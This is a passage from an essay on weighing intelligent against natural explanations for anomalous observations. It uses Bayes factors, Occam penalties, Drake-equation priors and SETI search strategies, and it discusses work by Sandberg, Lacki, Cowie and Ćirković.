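A reader of *Occam's Razor* on the forum LessWrong makes a more practical objection. Norse people knew about angry human beings, so their model of the world already had to include angry agents. Their language carried useful information about their surroundings, and they would have done badly to replace it with a measure of complexity based on Turing machines, the idealised computers that Solomonoff used. The reader concludes that English is a fine language for judging complexity. That seems right for life among people, where agents cause much of what happens, but it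 is less clear that a language developed for that life is a good guide to events near another star.

So nobody can give an agreed number of bits for a civilisation. The complaint about the useless prologue still holds, because a statement that fits every possible observation equally well does not shorten the description of any of them in any ordinary language. We can make the same complaint using likelihoods, which do not require choosing a computer.

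### The Occam factor

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, connect simplicity with sharp predictions. In one of their examples, a friend who likes pranks offers to toss a coin to decide who does a chore. The friend wins on heads. If the coin has two heads, five tosses are certain to give five heads, so a single tail would refute that hypothesis. A fair coin can give any sequence, and the probability of five heads is 1/32. Five heads therefore give a Bayes factor of 32 in favour of the two-headed coin, even though a fair coin could also have produced them.

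Their main example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves by about 43 arc-seconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. (An arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree.) Astronomers suggested an unseen planet, rings of matter around the Sun, and a slight change to Newton's law of gravitation. Each proposal had a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the measurements. Einstein's general theory of relativity had no such quantity and predicted 42.9 arc-seconds.

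A 1921 paper gave the measured value as 41.6 arc-seconds, with a standard error of about 2. Jefferys and Berger calculate a probability density of 0.16 at that value under Einstein's theory. They represent the adjustable theories with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds, since a much larger effect would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. The curve's density at 41.6 is 0.0056. The Bayes factor is 0.16 divided by 0.0056, or about 28.6 in Einstein's favour, even though both kinds of theory could account for the measurement.

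Jefferys and Berger found that changing the width of the bell curve from 50 never brings the factor below 27.7. For any curve that is symmetrical and falls away on both sides of zero, the factor is at least 15.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives a general formula for the penalty:

likelihood of the hypothesis ≈ likelihood of its best-fitting version × Occam factor

If a hypothesis has one adjustable quantity, and every value in some range was equally probable beforehand, the Occam factor is the width of the range that remains plausible after the observation divided by the width of the original range. MacKay also describes the hypothesis as many separate versions, only one of which remains plausible after the observation. The Occam factor is then one divided by the number of versions.

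The penalty can be very large. MacKay asks what rule produced the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. One answer is "add 4". Another is to calculate each number from the one before it, x, as −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, which fits just as well and gives −19.9 as the next number. If "add n" can start from any whole number between −50 and 50, and n has the same range, the probability of these four numbers is 1/101², or about 0.0001. The cubic rule has three adjustable fractions, and with similar ranges for their numerators and denominators the probability is about 2.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. MacKay gave the two rules equal priors, and "add 4" is still about forty million times more probable than the cubic rule.

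Now suppose that a radio source could show any of 1,000 patterns. A civilisation might send any of them, and we have no reason to expect one more than another, so each has a probability of 0.001 if the source is intelligent. A proposed natural mechanism can produce only ten of the patterns, each with a probability of 0.1. If a telescope records one of those ten, the Bayes factor is 0.1 divided by 0.001, which favours the mechanism by 100 to 1. Any of the other 990 patterns would refute the mechanism.

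Nobody knows how many patterns a civilisation might send. With a million of them, the factor would be 100,000. The example also assumes that somebody has described the mechanism. "Some unknown natural process" is compatible with all 1,000 patterns too, and if we spread its probability evenly, each pattern gets 0.001, the same as under the intelligent explanation. The observation then favours neither explanation, and the choice between them depends on the priors.

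The Occam factor also penalizes flexible natural explanations. The astronomer Malcolm Longair remarked in *Galaxy Formation* that "there is no limit to the ingenuity of astronomers and astrophysicists" in reconciling theory with observation, and that extra parameters make this easier. Ćirković (2022) quotes him in *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity* as a warning that we may always be able to find a natural explanation, even for something artificial. The Occam factor reduces that danger because a natural model with enough adjustable parts to fit anything must spread its probability thinly over many possible observations.

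### Choosing the aliens to fit the pattern

Someone who favours the intelligent explanation may reply that they meant specifically a civilisation that wants other species to notice it, and that such a civilisation would send this very pattern half the time. That gives a likelihood of 0.5, five times the mechanism's 0.1.

But this version was only a small part of the original hypothesis. Imagine that the hypothesis consists of 500 equally probable versions, each of which allows two of the 1,000 patterns. The version that fits has a likelihood of 0.5, but it holds only 1/500 of the hypothesis's probability. Its contribution is therefore:

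1/500 × 0.5 = 0.001

This is the same as the civilisation hypothesis contributed before anyone narrowed it down, because narrowing it raises the likelihood and lowers the prior by the same factor. The narrow version would do better only if we had reasons, independent of the pattern, to give it a larger share of the probability. With a fifth instead of 1/500, it would contribute 0.1 and match the mechanism.

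The narrow version is useful for predicting something new. The pattern has ruled out the other 499 versions, so the civilisation hypothesis now makes the same predictions as this version. Suppose it puts the transmitter on a planet. The frequency of the signal should then rise and fall slightly as the planet moves towards us and away again. This version gives such a drift a probability of 0.8, while the natural mechanism gives it 0.01. If astronomers find the drift, that observation favours the civilisation by a Bayes factor of 80. Together, the two observations favour the mechanism by only 100 to 80, or 5 to 4, and another success of this kind would put the civilisation ahead.

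Adding detail can also make a hypothesis seem more probable than it is. Ćirković makes this criticism of the proposal that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua was an alien artefact and a solar sail, a thin sheet that sunlight pushes along. By the rule behind Sober's razor of silence, "it is an artefact and a solar sail" cannot be more probable than "it is an artefact". Psychologists call judging the more detailed claim more probable the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second.

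Ćirković emailed the question about the artefact to about a dozen astrobiologists and reports that they did even worse than the people who were asked about Linda. His poll was small and informal, and he gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. The sail is tempting because it would explain why sunlight seemed to push the object. Adding it raises the likelihood of the observation but lowers the prior probability of the story, as in the calculation with 500 versions. People who are asked how probable the story is may instead be judging how well it would explain what they have just read.

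Ćirković suspects that we imagine sails because our own engineers are working on them. The philosopher Christopher Cowie had argued that sails should be more common than Dyson spheres, which are structures that surround a star to collect its light, because any species able to build a Dyson sphere could also build a sail. Ćirković replies that an alien who reasoned this way about Earth would expect to see more horse-drawn chariots than jet aircraft, since people who can build jets can also build chariots. The alien would be wrong, because new technologies replace old ones. This is a good objection to Cowie's inference, but it generalises from a single planet, so it does not give us a reliable list of what aliens build, and the shares we give to different alien technologies remain guesses.

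### Aliens who can explain anything and avoid anyone

*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (Kipping and Wright, 2023) names two features of aliens that make them hard to test for. "Unbounded explanatory capacity" means that sufficiently advanced aliens could produce any phenomenon, from the appearance of distant galaxies to a door that swings at night. "Unbounded avoidance capacity" means that sufficiently elusive aliens could escape any search. If a survey of the surface of Mars finds no life, for example, there may still be life deep underground.

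They then consider an experiment, "Experiment A", that counts an observation as a success whenever aliens could explain it. To see why it is useless, let T be the probability that an experiment detects aliens where they are present, and C the probability that it gives a positive result for some other reason. Compare the hypothesis that aliens are absent everywhere with the hypothesis that they are present at some unknown fraction of targets. If every fraction from zero to one is equally probable, the average is one half. For a single target, this gives:

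P(positive | no aliens) = C

P(positive | aliens at some targets) = C + (1 − C) × T/2

Dividing the second line by the first gives the Bayes factor for a positive result:

Bayes factor = 1 + (T/2) × (1/C − 1)

A positive result from a good experiment, with T = 0.8 and C = 0.01, has a Bayes factor of 40.6. In Experiment A, every observation is a success whether or not aliens exist, so C = 1, the Bayes factor is 1, and the result does not change the odds.

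Avoidance has a similar effect. The Bayes factor for a negative result is 1 − T/2, which is 0.6 for the good experiment, so finding nothing is modest evidence against aliens. If the aliens can always hide, T = 0 and both Bayes factors equal 1, so neither result is evidence either way. Kipping and Wright argue that any other value for T, even a small one such as 0.01, depends on how elusive the aliens are, which nobody knows before finding some.

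They also say that unbounded explanatory capacity makes the likelihood of any observation approach one. But the 1,000 patterns exclude one another, so their probabilities under a single hypothesis cannot add up to more than one. The verdict "aliens could have done this" has a probability of one, while the particular pattern still has a probability of 0.001. An alien hypothesis without limits therefore does worse than the Bayes factor of 1 suggests. The verdict is neutral, but the pattern itself favours any rival that gave it a higher probability.

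Kipping and Wright propose looking instead for observations that aliens could produce but no other known process could. Scientists can study how often known processes and faulty instruments imitate such an observation, so they may be able to estimate T and C. However, finding one would not yet point to aliens, because an unknown process might be responsible. Kipping and Wright derive a limit on how probable such a process can be if aliens are to be the favored explanation.

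Even this design can fail if people assume too much about the aliens. To measure how often witnesses report strange craft by mistake, researchers would need to test them under a sky that certainly contained no aliens. But some believers hold that alien craft are present all over the world and can evade detection. Kipping and Wright point out that researchers could then use a sky as the control only by first rejecting the hypothesis they wanted to test.

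### Whether we must know what the designer wants

Elliott Sober developed a related objection to design arguments in biology. Someone who says that a designer made the human eye needs to show that a designer would probably have given it the features it has, which depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. Those features are probable if the designer wanted eyes like ours, but improbable if the designer preferred a different arrangement. Sober argues that we cannot say how probable a designer would make these features without independent knowledge of the designer's aims and abilities.

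We cannot fill the gap by inspecting the eye and concluding that the designer must have wanted it. That would be like seeing the pattern and then picking the one version in 500 that fits it. Showing that chance would hardly ever produce an eye doesn't help either, because an eye might be even less probable under design. We need some independent reason to think that the observation is more probable under design than under the alternative, though Sober does not require us to know exactly what the designer wanted.

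Applied very strictly, this requirement would rule out inferences that everyone accepts. Archaeologists sometimes recognise a carved object as human work without knowing what it was for. Plantinga's explorers, who found working tractors on a distant planet, could infer that someone had built them without knowing what the owners grew. Both inferences, though, use a good deal of background knowledge. We know what human hands and tools do to stone, and we recognise tractors because we build them.

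The evidence from an unusual signal depends only on the ratio of its likelihoods under the two explanations, so a rough lower limit on the likelihood under the intelligent one may be enough. Suppose we are confident only that a civilisation would send a certain kind of signal at least one time in 1,000, while known natural processes would produce it one time in a billion. The Bayes factor favouring a civilisation over those processes is then at least a million, even if we don't know why a civilisation would send the signal. But we still need a reason for the figure of one in 1,000. Searchers look for that reason in physics, which constrains a civilisation whatever it wants, and add assumptions about its aims where physics is not enough.

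### Narrow signals, waste heat and messages

Radio searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly look for a narrowband signal, which puts its power into a very small range of frequencies. Natural sources spread their energy much more widely. According to the astronomer Seth Shostak, in *SETI and Intelligent Design*, even masers, the clouds of gas that are nature's most efficient radio emitters, cover hundreds of times more of the radio band than the signals searchers look for. Searchers can also check for the slow change in frequency that a planet's rotation and orbit should cause in a signal sent from its surface.

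Searchers assume that somebody uses radio, transmits with enough power to reach us, and concentrates that power in a narrow band. Shostak expects a narrow band because sending a message that way takes far less energy than sending it across the whole spectrum. This is a modest assumption about the sender's aims. Human transmitters are also narrowband, so searchers must rule out a signal from Earth. The "Wow!" signal of 1977 was strong and narrowband, but it has not repeated, and the data are not enough to tell whether it came from outside the solar system. Kipping and Wright suggest looking for the twinkling that gas between the stars would cause in a radio signal from far away.

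A search for waste heat needs fewer assumptions about what aliens want. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* assumes that energy is conserved, that the laws of thermodynamics hold, and that nothing travels much faster than light. A star like the Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly 40 trillion times the power that people generate. If a civilisation surrounds its star with collectors and uses the energy for anything at all, nearly all of it eventually has to leave as heat. The temperature of a complete shell that radiates outwards follows from the star's power L and the shell's radius R:

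T = [L / (4πR²σ)]<sup>1/4</sup>

Here T is the temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. A shell as wide as Earth's orbit would have a temperature of about 400 kelvin (around 125°C) and shine most brightly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. A shell four times as wide would be at 200 kelvin and shine most brightly at about 14 micrometres. We can calculate these values without knowing what the builders do with the energy. Because the energy must eventually leave the shell as heat, the builders' ability to avoid detection is limited even if they send no signals.

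The search assumes that some civilisation uses a large share of the light of a star or a whole galaxy, because the waste heat from one with our own energy supply would be far too faint to detect. Warm dust around a star is a rival natural explanation, since it also absorbs visible light and gives off infrared. The observation is likely if there is such a civilisation, but it may also be likely if there is only dust, so the Bayes factor can still be close to 1. According to the paper, waste heat alone may not rule out natural causes. The paper suggests pointing radio telescopes at the most suspicious sources, where a message could provide the missing evidence.

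Researchers have found it difficult to say what makes a signal artificial. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, lists several proposed criteria that turned out to be insufficient, including a very small source, a signal that varies with time, and circular polarisation, in which the direction of the wave's electric field rotates. The Russian radio astronomer Vsevolod Troitskii thought researchers could agree that a beacon should differ clearly from natural radiation and carry some information about the civilisation that sent it.

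Nikolai Kardashev suggested requiring at least 10 to 100 bits of information, which is a very wide range. A random source matches a particular ten-bit pattern about once in 1,024 tries, so someone who checked a million random signals would expect nearly a thousand matches. Philip Morrison likewise warned that anyone who looks for long enough will find rare things. For a particular pattern of 100 bits, the probability of a match is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, too low for any realistic search to produce one by luck. This holds only if the searcher can specify the pattern without first looking at the signal, for example because it lists the prime numbers, since any string of 100 random bits is just as improbable as any other.

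The information criterion also assumes that the sender wants strangers to understand. According to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the most efficient code looks like random noise to anyone who does not know how to read it. A civilisation that cared only about efficiency could therefore send many messages that nobody else would recognise. Freitas expects that senders who want attention would add a simpler "call signal". Shostak's argument from economy applies to the choice of frequency band and gives no reason to expect a message that is easy to decode.

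Kipping and Wright think a detailed message would be one of the few discoveries for which we could already confidently rule out an unknown natural process. But Shostak notes that present instruments are largely insensitive to any message a signal might carry. They would detect the signal's steady tone, and someone would then have to look for the message.

### How this differs from intelligent design

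Supporters of intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer, have cited SETI in their defence. They say that scientists would accept a complex radio signal as proof of intelligence, so they should also accept the complexity of DNA. Shostak answers that searchers are looking for artificial signals, which need not be complex. An endless pure tone is about as simple as a signal can be. Similarly, a giant green square in another solar system would be good evidence of builders, although it would not be complex. For Shostak, a signal seems artificial if it is organised and efficient and comes from a place where nobody expects or observes anything like it. He argues that DNA is not efficient in this way, because it contains junk and redundancy.

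Efficiency is the weaker part of this answer because it depends on assumptions about what the sender wants. People build plenty of inefficient things, so junk in DNA does not show that nobody designed it. The context matters more. We know a lot about what stars, gas and planets emit, and no known natural process produces a powerful tone at a single frequency, whereas evolution explains DNA in detail, including the junk. A civilisation, unlike a supernatural designer, must also have a source of energy and get rid of its heat, which limits the searchers' hypothesis.

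The philosopher Lewis White Beck doubted in 1971 that artefacts other than signals could ever be convincing evidence of a civilisation. He expected that we would always be tempted to apply Occam's razor and call them natural, unless intelligible signals had already shown that the civilisation existed. Ćirković quotes him as one of the few people who saw the problem early. Beck's pessimism is reasonable for an object that merely looks odd, but less reasonable for a structure whose temperature and brightness were calculated in advance, at least where dust would give a different result.

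Some searchers prefer not to guess what aliens would build. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, review proposals that range from objects on Earth to the engineering of whole galaxies, and recommend anomaly detection as an "agnostic" strategy. Researchers look for anything that stands out from the rest of the data, so that they don't miss a sign of technology merely because nobody imagined it. But since nobody predicted the anomaly, it has only a small likelihood under the civilisation hypothesis, like the 0.001 for each of the 1,000 patterns. To make a better case, supporters of the hypothesis have to choose a definite version of it, say what else should be visible if that version is true, and then look.

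## Estimating the prior for a civilisation

A successful prediction multiplies the odds that a civilisation caused an observation, so the final odds depend on the prior odds. People who argue about the prior odds often confuse three questions: whether other civilisations exist, whether anything they make or send comes within range of our instruments, and whether a civilisation caused the observation at hand. The prior in Bayes' theorem is the probability that a civilisation caused the observation, which can be tiny even if other civilisations certainly exist.

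### From existence to a share of what we notice

Suppose a survey notices 1,000 natural objects from other stars passing through the solar system each century. Suppose also that civilisations certainly exist, and that their probes pass often enough for the survey to notice one per century on average. When the survey picks up a new object, and before anyone studies its details, the probability that it is a probe equals the probes' share of everything the survey notices:

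1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

If we give civilisations only a 50% chance of existing, the prior for a probe falls to about 0.0005. Now suppose the object drifts off course in a way that half of all probes do, but only one natural object in 1,000 does. The Bayes factor is 500. Even for someone certain that civilisations exist, this raises the odds of a probe from 1:1,000 to only 1:2, so the object is still probably natural.

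This share counts only things that would be noticed, so probes too small or dark to see don't raise it. Finding ten times as many probes and ten times as many rocks leaves it unchanged. The size of the galaxy therefore supports the civilisational explanation less than people tend to assume, because more stars mean more natural objects as well as more places for civilisations. For a radio signal, the relevant share is alien transmissions as a fraction of all signals that pass the searchers' filters, including interference from Earth.

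### The Drake equation

The usual starting point for estimating how many civilisations exist is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R<sub>*</sub> × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. Published estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that even this spread is too narrow, because most people who use the Drake equation multiply together a single best guess for each factor. The table explains the factors and gives the range the paper uses for each.

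| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R<sub>*</sub> | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f<sub>p</sub> | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n<sub>e</sub> | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f<sub>l</sub> | Fraction of habitable planets where life starts | Practically 0 to 1 |
| f<sub>i</sub> | Fraction of planets with life where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
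| f<sub>c</sub> | Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Sandberg and colleagues imagine a galaxy of 100 billion stars to show why best guesses mislead. The probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion, so we should expect 100 civilisations. If every factor were exactly 0.1, the probability of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.

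A computer then drew each factor at random from its range, many times over. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws. When several factors are low together, their product drops below one in 100 billion and the galaxy is probably empty. The average number of civilisations was 100, but most of that average came from a minority of very crowded galaxies, and in half the draws the expected number was below about nine.

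For the real galaxy they used two methods. In the first, they collected the published values of each factor, picked one value per factor at random and multiplied them, repeating this many times. The median result was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million. But in 30% of the draws N was below 1, which they took to mean that we are alone in the galaxy, and in 10% it was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe.

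The second method used the ranges in the table. For most factors, Sandberg and colleagues spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so a value between 0.01 and 0.1 was as probable as one between 0.1 and 1. The mean was 27 million civilisations, but the median was 0.32. The probability that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on the origin of life. Nobody knows which reactions started it or how much of a planet's surface could have hosted them, so Sandberg and colleagues represented the rate at which life starts with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one start per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives a probability of about 42% that the rate is below one start per ten billion planets. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the probability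 would be about 2%. Changing the other factors matters less. With all of them at the most optimistic published values, the probability of being alone in the galaxy was still 41%.

Someone who thinks, as Lane does, that chemists already understand the origin of life fairly well can therefore reject the result. Lane cites how early life appeared on Earth and recent laboratory work that removed apparent obstacles. The early start is weaker evidence than it looks, because if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have observers, however rare such planets are. The laboratory work is better evidence, but it shows that a step is possible, not how often it happens on a lifeless planet.

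### Spreading belief over the number of conditions

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, looks for a prior that assumes even less. Let P be the probability that intelligence evolves at a suitable site, such as a rocky planet. The physicist Max Tegmark had suggested giving every order of magnitude of P equal probability. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>21</sup> rocky planets, so it probably contains other intelligent life only if P is above about 10<sup>−21</sup>. But P could as easily be 10<sup>−100</sup> or far less, so most of the probability goes to values at which we are probably alone in the observable universe.

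The lower limit of the range for P is hard to choose. Physics allows at most about e<sup>3×10¹²²</sup> arrangements of the observable universe, so one might let P go as low as one divided by that number. The prior for the existence of other civilisations is then about 10<sup>−122</sup>, which no discovery could overcome. Even if a telescope appeared to show aliens, fraud or hallucination would always be the more probable explanation.

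Lacki thinks people disagree about P because they disagree about how many conditions intelligence requires. If each condition holds half the time, P is about one in 1,000 for ten conditions and about 10<sup>−30</sup> for 100. Since we don't know even the order of magnitude of the number of conditions, Lacki gives equal probability to 1 to 10 conditions, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on. The number of conditions is proportional to the logarithm of P, so this spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of that logarithm. Lacki uses ln(1 − ln P), where the added 1 keeps the expression finite when P equals 1.

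With n sites and a lowest possible value P<sub>min</sub>, the probability that intelligence has arisen at one or more of the other sites is approximately:

ln(1 + ln n) / ln(1 − ln P<sub>min</sub>)

In the main case, n is 4.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> rocky planets, and P<sub>min</sub> is about e<sup>−4,000,000,000</sup>, based on the number of possible genome sequences. The result is 3.88 divided by 22.1, or 18%. It falls to 1.4% if P<sub>min</sub> is based on the number of arrangements of the whole universe. It rises to 47% if P<sub>min</sub> is based on the number of possible protein shapes and each planet has as many chances to produce intelligence as physics allows.

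Lacki's prior can respond to evidence. Lacki imagines a survey of ten billion planets that reports one with intelligent life, and sets P<sub>min</sub> at 10 to the power of −10<sup>100</sup>. Under Tegmark's prior, we would dismiss the discovery even if the chance of a faulty result were only one in 10<sup>90</sup>. Under Lacki's, we would believe it as long as that chance was well below one in 10,000.

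The range from 1.4% to 47% describes our confidence that another intelligent species has arisen anywhere in the observable universe. Lacki counts any species biologically capable of building interstellar transmitters, and mostly sets aside whether it ever builds one. The figures therefore don't measure how often a probe passes Earth, and 18% is not the prior probability that an odd object is artificial.

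Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 62% probability that there are other civilisations in the observable universe, even though they count only detectable ones. Two careful attempts to represent ignorance therefore differ by a factor of more than three in their main cases, and neither yet includes the probability that anything from those civilisations reaches us.

### When the prior is unknown

Given this ignorance, Christopher Cowie declines to put a number on the prior. In *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* he imagines coming home to hear church music, which he doesn't enjoy but his grandfather always did. His grandfather's presence would explain the music very well, but it is a bad explanation because his grandfather is long dead. Similarly, an alien artefact is a good explanation of a strange object only if there was a fair chance of encountering one.

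The comparison is not exact, because Cowie knows that his grandfather is dead, whereas nobody knows whether alien artefacts pass through the solar system. He claims that the chance of meeting one is unknown, which is weaker than claiming that it is low. A closer comparison would be hearing the music when the grandfather had sailed away forty years ago and never written, so that nobody knew whether he was still alive.

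Cowie thinks that this ignorance blocks the two usual arguments for an artefact. One is inference to the best explanation, where we accept whichever candidate explains the facts best. If we have no idea how good the alien explanation is, we cannot conclude that it is better than the natural one. Cowie accepts that we cannot call it worse either, but denies that this makes the chances fifty-fifty, because not knowing how two explanations compare is different from knowing that they are equal.

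The other argument proceeds by elimination. The astronomer Avi Loeb, who argues that 'Oumuamua is an artefact, appeals to Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once we have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. This works if the rejected explanations are impossible, but if they are only improbable, the remaining one may be even less likely. Someone with ten possible explanations could find serious faults in nine and accept the tenth only because nobody had examined it as closely.

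To show how improbable the remaining explanation might be, Cowie looks for a reasonable lower limit on the chance of meeting an artefact. He cites a 2021 study of evolutionary timescales by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, in which more than 99% of the calculated outcomes gave an Earth-age planet well under a 1% chance of producing intelligent life. Even if a million planets in the galaxy each launched one probe like Voyager 2, we would probably never come across any of the probes.

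Cowie seems right that we cannot name a single value for the prior, but a range of values can sometimes support a conclusion. Suppose every reasonable person puts the prior for an artefact between one in a trillion and one in 1,000. The table shows the probability of an artefact after evidence of different strengths, where the Bayes factor compares an artefact with all other explanations combined.

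| Bayes factor for an artefact | If the prior was one in a trillion | If the prior was one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in ten billion | 9% |
| 1 million | One in a million | 99.9% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Everybody should conclude that the object is probably natural if the Bayes factor is 100, and that it is an artefact if the factor is 10<sup>15</sup>. An unknown prior prevents agreement only when the evidence falls between these extremes. Evidence from a single odd object is likely to fall in that range, but a detailed message from another star might not. The calculation also assumes that we can work out the Bayes factor. Cowie adds that the true natural explanation may be one that nobody has thought of, which would make this difficult.

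### How failed searches change the prior

Cowie would "go low" if he had to choose a value. He cites the median of 0.32 civilisations from Sandberg and colleagues, and their estimates of the chance that we are alone. Those numbers concern whether other civilisations exist, but the mean matters more than the median when judging what caused a single observation.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that probes make up a tenth of the objects we notice, and a 99% chance that there are no probes. The median estimate of the probes' share is zero, but the prior probability that a new object is a probe is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. That prior comes entirely from the scenario in which probes exist, so a search that ruled out this scenario would reduce the prior to zero, even though it would raise the probability that there are no probes only from 99% to 100%.

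Sandberg and colleagues calculated how several kinds of failed search should change their estimates. The absence of settlers changes them most. Most published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age.

| Evidence taken into account | Mean N | Median N | Probability that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
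| None | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars studied | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 78,000 | 0.0048 | 57% |
| No civilisation using the energy of a whole galaxy in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 19 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 66% |
| No settlers in our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8.1 × 10<sup>−35</sup> | 99.6% |

Finding nobody within 59 light-years raises the probability that we are alone by only five percentage points, but it cuts the mean number of civilisations by a factor of about 350. If the number of artefacts we notice is proportional to the number of civilisations, the prior for an artefact falls by about the same factor. The absence of settlers cuts it by a factor of hundreds of millions. This supports Cowie's low guess much better than the median does.

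That conclusion assumes that we would have recognised the settlers. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a systematic failure, in which civilisations are present but every search misses them for the same reason. If this has a probability of 10%, the mean cannot fall below 2.7 million, a tenth of 27 million, however many searches fail. But whatever hides those civilisations from every search would probably keep us from noticing their artefacts too. Allowing for hidden civilisations therefore makes it more probable that others exist, but does little to raise the probability that a particular odd object is theirs.

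Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, examines a more hopeful explanation for the failed searches, that alien signals have already reached Earth and we missed them. A "contact" is any artificial emission that crosses Earth, such as a radio beam or the waste heat of a huge structure. Grimaldi asks how many contacts we must have missed in the 65 years since the first search for there to be a 95% chance that a detectable emission is crossing Earth now.

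The answer depends on how far our instruments can see. Let π be the fraction of the galaxy's emitters within range. If emissions last much longer than 65 years, Grimaldi's formula for the number of missed contacts reduces to:

n = ln 20 / ln(1 + π)

If we could detect emitters anywhere in the galaxy, π would be 1, and five missed contacts would be enough. If only one emitter in 1,000 were in range, we would need to have missed about 3,000. For distances of a few hundred light-years, we may need to have missed more contacts than there are habitable planets in that region. Having missed a few signals is therefore no reason to expect one from nearby. Grimaldi concludes that searches should reach several thousand light-years, and that even then only a few detectable emissions are likely.

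If no emission has crossed Earth in those 65 years, earlier work by Grimaldi implies that the whole galaxy produces fewer than about one to five emissions per century. In both cases, the failed searches put an upper limit on how common detectable emissions are. The searches would also find nothing in a galaxy full of quiet civilisations, but such civilisations would not do much to explain a signal.

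### Probes or large structures

The prior also depends on what the aliens supposedly built. Cowie favoured solar sails over Dyson spheres because they are easier to make, and Ćirković answered that people who can build jets no longer travel by chariot. On Earth, jets came about 4,000 years after chariots. Other civilisations may be ahead of us by much more than that, since the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is about 6.4 billion years old and Earth is about 4.6 billion. Ćirković thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the first alien technology we found were something our engineers could build within 10 to 50 years.

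Ćirković also argues that observers are more likely to see a Dyson sphere than a small probe. Only the inhabitants of the planetary system that a probe visits can detect it, and only for a short time. Astronomers observed 'Oumuamua for about two months. Observers all over the galaxy could detect a Dyson sphere, which might last for millions or billions of years, even after its builders had gone. He estimates that these differences favour observing Dyson spheres by perhaps 6 to 12 orders of magnitude.

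The argument from technology doesn't account for how much longer abandoned objects can last in space than on Earth. Chariots disappeared because people stopped making them and the old ones rotted. An abandoned probe between the stars has little to destroy it, so obsolete probes could accumulate for a very long time. The argument from observation is stronger and gives searchers a good reason to look for large structures.

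Ćirković's estimate doesn't show that an odd star is more likely to be artificial than an odd object passing the Sun. That probability depends on the share of Dyson spheres among all the stars that look odd, and the estimate leaves out the natural ones. An instrument that can find a Dyson sphere on the far side of the galaxy also records many ordinary stars, some of them surrounded by warm dust that can be mistaken for one. Long-lived structures that are visible from everywhere are also the easiest to rule out, so failed searches count more heavily against them than against small probes.

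### Unidentified anomalous phenomena

All these questions arise for unidentified anomalous phenomena, which is now the official name for most of what people used to call UFOs. Lane defends the hypothesis that at least one report of such a phenomenon reflects a civilisation's activity on Earth. Lane's prior depends on whether a fair number of civilisations have existed in the galaxy, whether at least one sent out probes to watch other planets, and whether those probes have had time to arrive.

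Lane thinks a civilisation would probably send probes, because any rational civilisation would want to survive and gather information, and so would have reason to watch possible rivals in secret. Lane also thinks the probes would probably arrive, because probes that copied themselves from local materials and travelled at 1% of the speed of light could spread from the centre of the galaxy to its edge in about five million years. Lane cites an estimate of roughly three million civilisations, which assumes that life on a suitable planet develops technology within five billion years. That assumption covers some of the steps whose probability nobody knows, so the estimate has the same weakness as one made by multiplying best guesses.

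Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, accepts that there are other civilisations but concludes that reports of anomalous phenomena are unlikely to involve visitors from them. Under a principle of "radical mundanity", Corbet supposes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, all stuck at a level of technology not far above ours. They would lose interest in exploring after meeting a few similar neighbours and worry about self-copying probes getting out of control.

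The figure of 100,000 is the logarithmic midpoint between one and about ten billion civilisations, and Corbet calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Corbet also admits that the argument is weakest where it requires every civilisation to hold back. Lane's argument requires only one civilisation that does not hold back, but that civilisation must want secrecy and still be seen. Both arguments rest on assumptions about the motives of species nobody has met, so they show how uncertain the prior is more than they reduce that uncertainty.

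Even if Lane is right about the probes, the prior probability that any particular report came from one may be tiny. If one report in 100,000 came from an alien probe, Lane's hypothesis would be true, but a report picked at random would still have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having come from a probe.

#### Explained and unexplained reports

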